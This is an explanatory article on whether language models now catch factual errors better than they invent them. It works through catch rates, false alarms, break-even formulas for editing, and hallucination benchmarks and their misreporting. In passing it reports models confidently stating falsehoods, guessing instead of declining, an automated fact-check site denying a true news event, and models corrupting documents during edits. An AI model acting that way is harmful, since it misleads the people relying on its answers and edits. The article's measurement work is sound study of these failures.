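# Are language models now better at catching factual errors than at inventing them? The evidence, and how to test the claim

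## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People use LLMs to answer questions and draft articles, and some of the resulting statements are false but written as fluently as the true ones. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations. People also use LLMs to find errors in text that somebody else wrote.

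Some users report that recent models find real errors in texts that careful reviewers had already passed. Others keep getting confidently stated false answers, sometimes from the same products. These reports raise the possibility that language models are now better at catching factual errors than at inventing them, which would matter a lot to encyclopedias, newsrooms and scientific journals.

### Who holds what

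Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on 2 October 2025 that, as a hobby, he had been asking GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's models, to find errors in every Wikipedia page he read, and that almost every page had at least one. Tilman Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, quotes the post in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*. He then tried the same request on Wikipedia's featured articles, which have passed its strictest review.

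Brown's observation is weaker than it sounds, because a page contains many statements. Suppose a page makes 200 statements and each has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. About 87% of such pages would contain at least one error, even though 99% of the statements are true. Finding one real error per page also doesn't show how many errors the model missed, or how many of the errors it reported were not errors.

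In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Mike Caulfield draws on about fifteen years of teaching students to check facts. He wrote Deep Background, a 3,500-word set of instructions that has an ordinary paid chatbot analyse a claim, plan and run searches, and then test its first answer in a further round. With it he caught a professional fact-checking outlet in a mistake about the Nobel Prizes. He explains that people who misread a claim look for the document that fits their misreading, so a conventional search tends to confirm the mistake. A model that starts from the bare claim may lead them to a question they had not thought to ask. He does not extend this to every product, since the paid version of Google's AI Mode got the Nobel question right but a free version got it wrong. In his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, Caulfield also maintains that many apparent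 errors by models with search come from users who stopped the investigation too soon. But in an interview with AACE, an association for computing in education, he worried about people who pass on long generated texts full of facts that nobody has checked.

Kyle Kingsbury, who writes the blog aphyr, dismisses automated fact-checks as "text shaped like a fact check". He criticizes a website named Factually, which by his account has an LLM turn a user's question into search queries, runs up to three searches, and passes the top nine pages to LLMs that write the article. Two of its articles reported no credible evidence that federal agents had shot a Chicago pastor with a pepper ball. Agents had shot him, and Fox News had run the story, with video, on 8 October 2025. The articles carried a disclaimer that the findings rested on "the provided materials", but Kingsbury gives them no credit for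 it because the site chose those materials itself and they were irrelevant.

Caulfield and Kingsbury disagree less than their tones suggest, because they describe different systems. Caulfield's involves a paid model, a prompt that took months to refine, several rounds of searching and a person who opens the links at the end. Kingsbury's is a short automatic pipeline. Each could be right about his own system, and neither reports how often it catches or invents errors.

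Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, warns that a wrong answer inside a mostly correct summary, with a plausible citation attached, is harder for readers to spot than an obvious hallucination. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also co-founded an AI company, told the outlet that these systems are "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. Axios says only that the tools "might be" hallucinating less, and gives no series of error rates to show a decline.

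The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false stories circulating online, in some cases after the charity had published its own articles on them. Full Fact's more systematic study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found more mixed results. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere.

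### What counts as an invented error

A factual claim is one statement that somebody can judge true or false by itself. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands in Lyon" contains two claims, one true and one false. Counting claims rather than sentences, pages or answers puts a long article and a one-line reply on the same scale.

The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. *HAD* (2025), a paper on hallucination detection models, uses a common definition: output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context the model received. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for confidently incorrect responses and reports that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination do the same. Other papers also count expressions of uncertainty or reasoning errors, so two published hallucination rates may measure different things.

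For a comparison with error-catching, it is useful to define a hallucination, or invented error, narrowly as a false or unsupported claim that a model produces and that was not in the material it was given. The invention rate is the share of a model's own claims that are invented errors. Caulfield objects that most AI errors are not hallucinations in the original sense. Many are conflations, as when an AI-generated summary of the television series *Lost* mixed scenes from two finales, and others come from relying on a bad source. Under the narrow definition, the conflation still counts as an invented error because no source contained the merged episode, but a falsehood copied from a web page does not.

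Whether a false answer counts as invented therefore depends on what information the model was given. In closed-book answering, the model has only what it learned in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests this with 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models answer without external tools, so a retrieved page can't have contributed to a false answer.

When a model answers with search, it can invent an error or repeat one from its sources. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports an analysis by the New York Times and the startup Oumi, in which the summaries above Google's search results answered 91% of a set of factual questions correctly in February 2026, up from 85% the previous October. In one failure that The Decoder describes, concerning a river near Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's system found the right tourism page but then named a different river,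 which is an invention. In another, the system gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, so the error may well have come from the sources. The 9% of answers that were wrong include both kinds of error, so that figure is not an invention rate.

A model may also answer from a supplied document, such as a contract or a patient's record, and then errors are judged against that document. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), on AI tools for doctors, counts as an error any information in the output that the patient's data do not support. Omitting something in the record is also an error, but it does not change the invention rate because it adds no claim.

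Checkers work under the same range of conditions. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models used built-in knowledge, web search or evidence the researchers had selected. Comparing a checker that has web access with a writer that doesn't measures the effect of web access as well as the model's ability.

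### One hundred claims

A checker is the model, person or larger system that judges the claims. To score a checker, someone must already know which claims are false. The reference verdict is the judgement that the scorer treats as correct. Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker flags 8 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones.

| | False claims | True claims | All claims |
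|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Checker lets pass | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Error prevalence is the share of claims that are false before anyone checks them, here 10 in 100, or 10%. The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of those false claims that the checker flags, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags, here 9 in 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors, here 8 in 17, or 47%. Slightly more than half of this checker's flags are therefore wrong, even though it caught four in five errors and wrongly flagged only one in ten true claims.

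Plain accuracy doesn't show most of this. The checker gives the right verdict on 89 of the 100 claims, but a checker that never flags anything would get 90 right. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of research on fact-checking with LLMs, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual metrics can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. The checker in the table scores 85% on this measure, while the one that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

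Precision depends on the text as well as on the checker. With catch rate *c*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

A checker's flags are least reliable in well-edited texts, because errors there are rare. The checker in the table has a precision of 89% when half the claims in a text are false, but only 14% when 2% are false. On *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that look for faulty references in scientific papers, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct if 2% of references are faulty. By the formula, that implies a catch rate only about twice the false-alarm rate. Even the best tool in that comparison raises four or five false alarms for each real catch when 1–2% of references are faulty. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on content moderation, calculates that when one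 item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags wrong.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker that flags every claim catches every error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports both rates for models checking whether legal citations support the statements they accompany. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8% of the errors in one collection of legal texts, with a false-alarm rate of 13.1%, and 82.0% in another, with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%. With a "page-grounded" prompt, models caught more of the hard errors, but false-alarm rates rose by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points, so some of the apparent improvement came from models flagging citations more readily.

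### Two percentages with different denominators

Figures for the same checker can rest on different counts. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Measuring precision requires checking only the flagged items, but measuring the catch rate requires knowing how many errors there were to find. The researchers therefore planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60.0% of them. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, which would also require counting the correct claims in the papers.

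Catching errors and inventing them differ even more, starting with the kinds of error involved. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studied the corrections that newspapers print and found characteristic human slips, such as wrong units and, in Japanese, the wrong written characters for the intended word. Tests built around hallucinations do not concentrate on these slips, and the paper, by researchers at the publisher Nikkei, argues that the field has neglected errors in human writing since LLMs arrived. How well a model catches errors made by models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it catches human ones.

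The same output can also count as both a fact-checking error and an invention. Factually's articles about the pastor were a false alarm because they rejected a true claim. They also told readers something untrue in newly generated prose, so anyone auditing the site's text would count them as inventions.

The larger obstacle is that the catch rate and the invention rate are fractions of different things. The catch rate is the share of errors in a checked text that the model finds, and the invention rate is the share of the model's own claims that it invents. Suppose a model catches 80% of errors and invents 5% of its claims, and that it checks an article of 100 claims and then writes one of the same length. If 10 claims in the checked article are false, it catches 8 errors and invents 5 on average. If only 2 are false, it catches 1.6 on average and still invents 5. The two counts are equal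 when 6.25% of the claims in the checked article are false, so the same model, with both rates unchanged, can catch more errors than it invents with one article and fewer with another.

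## Stating the comparison so that it can be true or false

Because the catch rate and the invention rate are fractions of different things, subtracting one from the other can't show which ability is better. The claim that models catch errors better than they invent them has at least four readings, and a model could satisfy one and fail another:

- Ability: on the same facts, a model judges a proposed answer more reliably than it produces one.
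- Editing: when somebody applies a model's corrections to a given text, they remove more errors than they add.
- Total use: across everything people do with language models, the models remove more errors than they introduce.
- Trend: the balance has moved towards catching over time.

Noam Brown's remark about Wikipedia pages settles none of these.

### Ability

A test of ability keeps the facts fixed and changes only what the model is asked to do with them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) asked models to produce an answer, and also to judge whether a correct answer and a corrupted one were true. It calls the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the generation-verification gap. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores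 and rejected 88% of the false ones.

Its balanced accuracy as a judge is therefore 84%, but comparing that with its 50% accuracy at answering overstates its advantage at judging, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no verdicts right and almost none of the basketball scores. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfection earns 100, the verdicts score 68 and the answers about 50. The model is still better at judging answers about these games than at recalling the scores, but the gap is about 18 points instead of 34.

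The result also depends on how many of the proposed answers are false, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score for always giving the more common verdict. If one proposal in ten is false, GPT-5.4's rates on these games would produce 80.8% correct verdicts, less than the 90% from accepting every proposal.

Evidence would confirm the ability reading if a model's verdicts still scored higher than its own answers after such a correction, on the same facts and with the same access to sources, and would refute it if the advantage disappeared. The false candidates have to be plausible, because rejecting an absurd answer shows very little about a model's ability to catch errors.

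### Editing

A model can judge well and still edit badly. Judging a statement doesn't change the text, but an edit can correct a false statement or make a true one false. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) keeps measurements of judging and editing separate for this reason. If the comparison is read as a claim about editing, it concerns the net error change, which is the number of errors removed from a text minus the number added.

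Take a text with *n* claims and error prevalence *p*, so that *np* claims are false and *n*(1 − *p*) are true. Let *s* be the catch rate. The checker flags *nps* of the false claims. Let *c* now stand for the share of those caught errors that somebody repairs correctly (in the formula for precision, *c* was the catch rate). Then *npsc* errors disappear. With false-alarm rate *f*, the checker also flags *n*(1 − *p*)*f* true claims, and a share *h* of these false alarms turn a true claim into a false one. Subtracting the errors added from the errors removed gives

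$$\text{net errors removed} = n\,[\,p\,s\,c-(1-p)\,f\,h\,]$$

A positive result means that the text has fewer errors than before.

Consider a text of 1,000 claims, of which 3% are false. The checker catches 60% of the errors, 90% of the errors it catches are then corrected, and it wrongly flags 2% of the true claims. These numbers are illustrative. The checker catches 18 of the 30 false claims, and 16.2 of those are corrected. It also raises 19.4 false alarms on the 970 true claims. If an automatic system acts on every flag and every false alarm introduces an error (*h* = 1), the text ends with 3.2 more errors than it had. If a reviewer cuts *h* to 0.1, only about 1.9 false alarms introduce errors, and the text ends with about 14.3 fewer errors.

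Catching and repairing need separate terms because a model may be able to do one and not the other. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as three abilities to measure independently. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models flagged answers for revision but did not reliably fix them. Even with guidance based on the correct answers, models in two of the reported settings repaired only about 17% of their wrong answers, whereas guessing again at random would have repaired about 33%.

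The value of *h* depends on whether anyone applies the flag and on how the change affects the claim. Tilman Bayer's experiment with ChatGPT and Wikipedia's featured articles illustrates both. The article on redshift dated the start of certain supernova observations to 1988, and ChatGPT suggested 1998, the year the results came out. Bayer found the original sentence correct and left it alone, but an automatic editor would have made it false. ChatGPT also flagged three Latin plant names in an article about a bird. Bayer did not count them as errors because the cited source used the same unusual spellings, but he thought the common spellings would be better, so applying those false alarms would have done no damage.

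A cautious reviewer also rejects some good corrections. If the reviewer in the worked example rejected a fifth of the correct repairs, the net gain would fall from 14.3 errors to 11.0. Bayer, for example, thought ChatGPT was probably right to dispute a claim about Chris Pratt's place in a magazine ranking, but he left the claim in because the source cited in the article supported it.

Setting the net error change to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even prevalence:

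$$p^{*}=\frac{f\,h}{s\,c+f\,h}$$

Editing adds more errors than it removes when the prevalence of false claims is below this threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 3.6% if every false alarm does harm, just above the 3% of claims that are false. With review, the threshold drops to about 0.4%.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can repair a larger share of its mistakes than another model and still lose accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had openly available models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages and then reconsider their answers without new information. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 of its 349 wrong answers but broke 159 of its 2,921 right ones, so its accuracy fell. Olmo-3.1-32B repaired only 96 of its 463 wrong answers, but its accuracy rose because it broke just 40 of its 2,807 right ones. By the break-even formula, revision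 improves Llama's accuracy only if more than 13.5% of its first answers are wrong, and 10.7% were. Olmo's threshold is 6.4%, and 14.2% of its first answers were wrong. These rates come from models revising their own short answers, so they don't carry over to editing an encyclopedia.

To confirm the editing reading for a particular text, someone has to count its errors before and after the edits, using a reference verdict that doesn't come from the model. The two totals show whether the edits reduced the errors in that text, but they are little help in predicting what will happen with the next one. Reitich shows why with an earlier result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. GPT-4 could have broken eight correct answers and repaired none, or broken 17 and repaired all nine wrong ones. A procedure with the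 second pair of rates could improve a text that had many errors, but one that repairs nothing could not.

The formula assumes that unflagged claims stay as they are. That holds if only the flagged passages are changed, but people often ask a model to return the whole corrected document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. After 20 such interactions, the three best models, all from early 2026, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Giving models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help.

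Those tasks restructure whole documents, which is harder than correcting a date, so 25% is not an estimate for copy-editing. But in the worked example with review, about 951 true claims carry no flag. If rewriting the document corrupted just 1.5% of them, it would cancel the gain of 14.3 errors.

### Why careful texts are the hardest to improve

The table keeps the illustrative rates of the worked example and changes only the prevalence. Each row is a text of 1,000 claims.

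| Claims false at the start | Errors repaired | False alarms | Net errors removed, *h* = 1 | Net errors removed, *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0 | 18.0 | +36.0 | +52.2 |
| 3% | 16.2 | 19.4 | −3.2 | +14.3 |
| 1% | 5.4 | 19.8 | −14.4 | +3.4 |
| 0.3% | 1.6 | 19.9 | −18.3 | −0.4 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the claims in every text are true. The number of repairs falls in proportion to the number of errors. At an error rate of 0.3%, even the reviewed version is slightly worse than the original.

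Reitich expresses this as a multiplier, the number of right items for each wrong one. A procedure breaks even when the share of wrong items it corrects equals the share of right items it corrupts times this multiplier. The multiplier is 3 when 25% of the items are wrong, 19 when 5% are wrong, and about 32 when 3% are wrong. In the worked example, a repairer that fixed all 30 errors would still make the text worse if it corrupted more than 3.1% of the true claims.

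*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in speech transcription. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts without hearing the audio again. On computer-generated Russian speech, 79% of the drafts were already perfect, and the corrections raised the word error rate by 2.8 percentage points, from 2.4%. On two collections of natural speech, where the drafts had far more errors, the same kind of correction had no clear net effect. The collections also differ in language and type of speech, so the number of errors in the drafts may not fully explain the different results.

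Access to evidence made a large difference in the same experiment. The model introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of the error-free drafts without the audio, and between 1% and 3% with it. The instructions also differed, so they may account for some of the improvement. For an editor of factual text, the equivalent of the audio is the source behind each claim, and careful texts often rely on sources that a model can't open. ChatGPT rejected a date in a featured article on the siege of Tunis because the ancient historian Polybius doesn't give one. The date came from a modern book that the article cited, and Bayer suspects that the model had no access to it.

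Bayer's results only partly support the idea that the catch rate falls in careful texts because reviewers have already removed the obvious errors. One article on a skyscraper gave 70 floors in its summary box and 67 in its opening paragraph, apparently because of vandalism in 2020. Another equated 5 miles with 10 kilometres. Both errors were obvious, but they had survived where human readers tend to skim. A checker that reads every line may find such errors easily, but there are still few of them, so somebody has to examine each flag before changing anything. Bayer did so, and often spent considerable time learning about the topic first. His corrections are therefore evidence for a model combined with an experienced editor, not for a model editing alone.

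### When errors are not equally serious

So far each error has counted as one, whether it is a misspelled name or a wrong drug dose. To allow for severity, let $w_r$ be the average seriousness of the errors repaired and $w_a$ the average seriousness of the errors added:

$$\text{net severity removed} = n\,[\,p\,s\,c\,w_r-(1-p)\,f\,h\,w_a\,]$$

In the worked example with review, editing repairs 16.2 errors and adds 1.94. Suppose, again for illustration, that every repaired error is a trivial slip with a weight of 1, and that one in ten of the added errors is a wrong dose with a weight of 100, while the rest are also trivial. The added errors then have an average weight of 10.9 and a total weight of about 21, against 16.2 for the repairs. The edited text has 14 fewer errors but is more dangerous to use. Weighting can also favor a procedure that increases the number of errors. Applying every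 flag added a net 3.2 errors, but if the repaired errors had an average weight of 2 and the added ones an average weight of 1, editing would lower the weighted total by 13.

Failed repairs also matter here, although they don't change the plain count. In one medical recording, the speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug. The speech recogniser wrote "oxyconosol", which is not a drug, and Gemini changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. This made no difference to the word count of Kudryavtsev and colleagues, because one wrong word replaced another. But a pharmacist would probably query "oxyconosol" and might act on "oxycontin". A full weighted score would therefore add the change in seriousness for every failed repair of a caught error.

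Published evaluations weight changes differently. Zhang allows harmful changes to be weighted differently from helpful ones, but his experiments weight them equally. Laban and colleagues built a separate scoring rule for each of their 52 kinds of document. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but reordering the ingredient list does not affect it. Weights are partly a matter of judgement, so anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can determine which side of the comparison comes out ahead. Evaluators need to fix the weights beforehand and report the unweighted count alongside the weighted result.

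### Total use

Even a complete set of reliable rates would leave the total-use reading open, because it depends on how much of each activity takes place. Let *V* be the number of claims that people check and edit with models, *W* the number of claims that models write for them, *g* the net number of errors removed per checked claim, and *i* the invention rate. Then

$$\text{net errors removed across all use} = V\,g-W\,i$$

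if nobody corrects the inventions. Take *g* from the worked example with review, about 0.014, and an illustrative invention rate of 5%. Models would remove more errors than they introduce only if people checked at least 3.5 claims for every claim that a model wrote. With an invention rate of 1%, 0.7 would be enough. Nobody can say which side of the line the world is on without knowing the ratio of *V* to *W*.

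The best public data on use don't show how often people ask language models to check facts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, at a time when users were sending 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied, but that group includes translation and style edits, which can be done without checking facts.

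More recent figures have the same gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing. "Is this date right?" and "When did this happen?" would both count as asking, although the user wants a claim checked in the first case and a new claim in the second. The dataset leaves out use by organisations, where much professional editing presumably takes place. Messages are also the wrong unit, because one reply may contain a single claim and another a hundred.

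The ratio may also change over time. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and new users may divide their time between writing and checking differently from earlier ones.

To test the total-use reading, researchers would need a sample of real use, counts of the errors that models caught and invented in it, and a record of what people did afterwards. The record is needed because people may ignore a flagged error or delete an invented one before anyone else reads it. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count errors or the people who read them. A correction to a popular Wikipedia article may reach thousands of readers, while most chatbot answers have one.

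### Trend

The word "now" in the original claim suggests that something has changed. Testing this requires repeating the same measurement on successive models, with the same texts, instructions and access to sources. The change is confirmed if later models catch more errors for each one they add, and refuted if that ratio stays flat or falls. Models that once added ten errors for each one they removed, and now add two, would confirm the trend even though they still add more errors than they remove.

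Changes in the texts can easily be mistaken for changes in the models. Suppose writers improved and the prevalence of errors fell from 6% to 3%. With every flag applied, the checker in the worked example would go from removing a net 13.6 errors per 1,000 claims to adding a net 3.2, so it would seem to have got worse. For this reason, Reitich warns against comparing net changes between different starting levels without the two underlying rates.

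The document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues holds the tasks constant across several generations of OpenAI's models. After 20 interactions, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content by their score, GPT-5 preserved 48.3% and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. Progress was uneven, as the older GPT-4.1 scored 49.5%, slightly above GPT-5. On this test, newer models do much less damage to documents. However, the experiment gave the models no errors to find, so it supports only half of the trend reading. Testing the other half, that newer models are better at catching errors, requires catch rates and false-alarm rates from the same models.

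## Measuring how often models invent errors

Published hallucination rates for language models range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than the models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family when writing long answers on well-documented topics without web access. On the paper's own harder questions, which required models to cite sources, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%.

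A model's measured error rate depends on what the test asks, what the model may consult, what evaluators count and who judges the answers. Obscure questions produce more errors than familiar ones, and a model with search can look up facts it never learned. Evaluators may count errors by claim or by whole reply. The judge is usually another model, which also makes mistakes.

### Short questions with nothing to consult

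The simplest tests ask short closed-book questions, so each answer is a single factual claim and every wrong one counts as an invented error. OpenAI uses two such tests, SimpleQA, which has about four thousand questions, and PersonQA, which covers publicly available facts about people. The hardest questions concern things that few web pages mention. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of asking which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

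SimpleQA is nearly useless for testing models that can search the web, because it leaves them almost no room to improve. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of it correctly, and about 3% of the test is thought to be faulty.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) compiled *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark's 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, in effect the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declining to answer does not lower the score.

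When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test, shows much higher scores for the leaders, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 48 and 46.

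Models could score well by memorising the published questions, so Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.991.

### What the hallucination rate divides by

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which it calculates by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong. The following example illustrates the difference with two hypothetical models, each given 1,000 questions.

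| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 500 |
| Wrong | 258 | 180 |
| Declined | 42 | 320 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 36% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 27% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 18% |

Model A's hallucination rate is more than twice model B's, but an answer from either model is about equally likely to be wrong. Of the three measures, the share of given answers that are wrong is the closest to the invention rate, because a model that declines to answer makes no claim about the fact. Model A gives 200 more right answers than model B, but also 78 more wrong ones.

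arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post that cites Artificial Analysis, gives hallucination rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an openly available model from Z.ai. The post's description says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more. In April, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57%, the highest of any model at the time. If both figures are right, GPT-5.5 answered about 57 of every 100 questions correctly and 37 of the other 43 wrongly, so 39% of its answers were wrong. The same share of GLM-5.2's answers would have been wrong if it answered about 30% of the questions correctly. The threefold difference describes how readily the two models guess, but we can't tell whose answers are more reliable without knowing GLM-5.2's accuracy.

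The same arithmetic works for newer models. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis' definition) | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
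|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, older questions | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised test | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised test | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Removing easy questions makes accuracy hard to compare between the two versions, but it should affect the hallucination rate less, since that rate excludes every question a model got right.

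Journalists have mixed up these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a figure well below the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for it. The 4.2% is close to Argon's rate and to the share of all questions that Carbon gets wrong.

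### Knowing more facts, or knowing when to decline

A model can do better on a closed-book test by learning more facts or by getting better at abstention, which means declining to answer when it would be wrong. Yona and colleagues argue that most of the progress has come from learning more facts, and suspect that improving abstention may be fundamentally difficult.

The argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. Its confidence discriminates if the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and got 60% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to withhold.

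Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, most values for realistic factual questions fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep about 360 of the 750 right ones and 19 of the 250 wrong ones.

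Yona and colleagues call this loss a utility tax. It is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They think developers are often unwilling to accept this loss, citing results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models rarely refused to answer and made many errors, while the models that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers.

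Some of the newest figures fit the argument. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model, but it gives a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the rest. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience even though it answers more often when it is uncertain, so the gain must have come from greater factual knowledge.

Gemini 4 Carbon's result is harder to explain this way. It answers about as large a share of the questions correctly as GPT-5.5 did in April, on a harder set, but it answers only 5% wrongly instead of 37%. Most of that difference must come from declining to answer. The scores don't show how many of the declined questions Carbon would have answered correctly.

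A rough estimate assumes that a model's confidence scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for its right answers and one for its wrong answers. If Carbon would get 68% of the questions right when made to answer all of them, matching Fable 5.1's accuracy, its actual results imply an AUROC of about 0.94. If its AUROC were 0.85, it would have to get about 78% right. So either Carbon separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than the models in those earlier studies did, or it can answer considerably more questions correctly than any model has so far on this test. Making it answer every question would show which. Either way, the claim that gains come mainly from greater factual knowledge looks weaker for Carbon than for the models that Yona and colleagues examined.

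Argon looks more like a model that gives up correct answers to avoid wrong ones. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can be no higher than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that limits its accuracy to about 48%. Argon gives two or three fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also at least ten fewer right ones.

An experiment by Fan and colleagues helps explain when models decline to answer. They wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Models were more likely to decline questions about the nonexistent works and more likely to invent answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure one leaves enough to make a guess worthwhile.

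The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it increased hallucinations or made models less willing to decline. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning switched on, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

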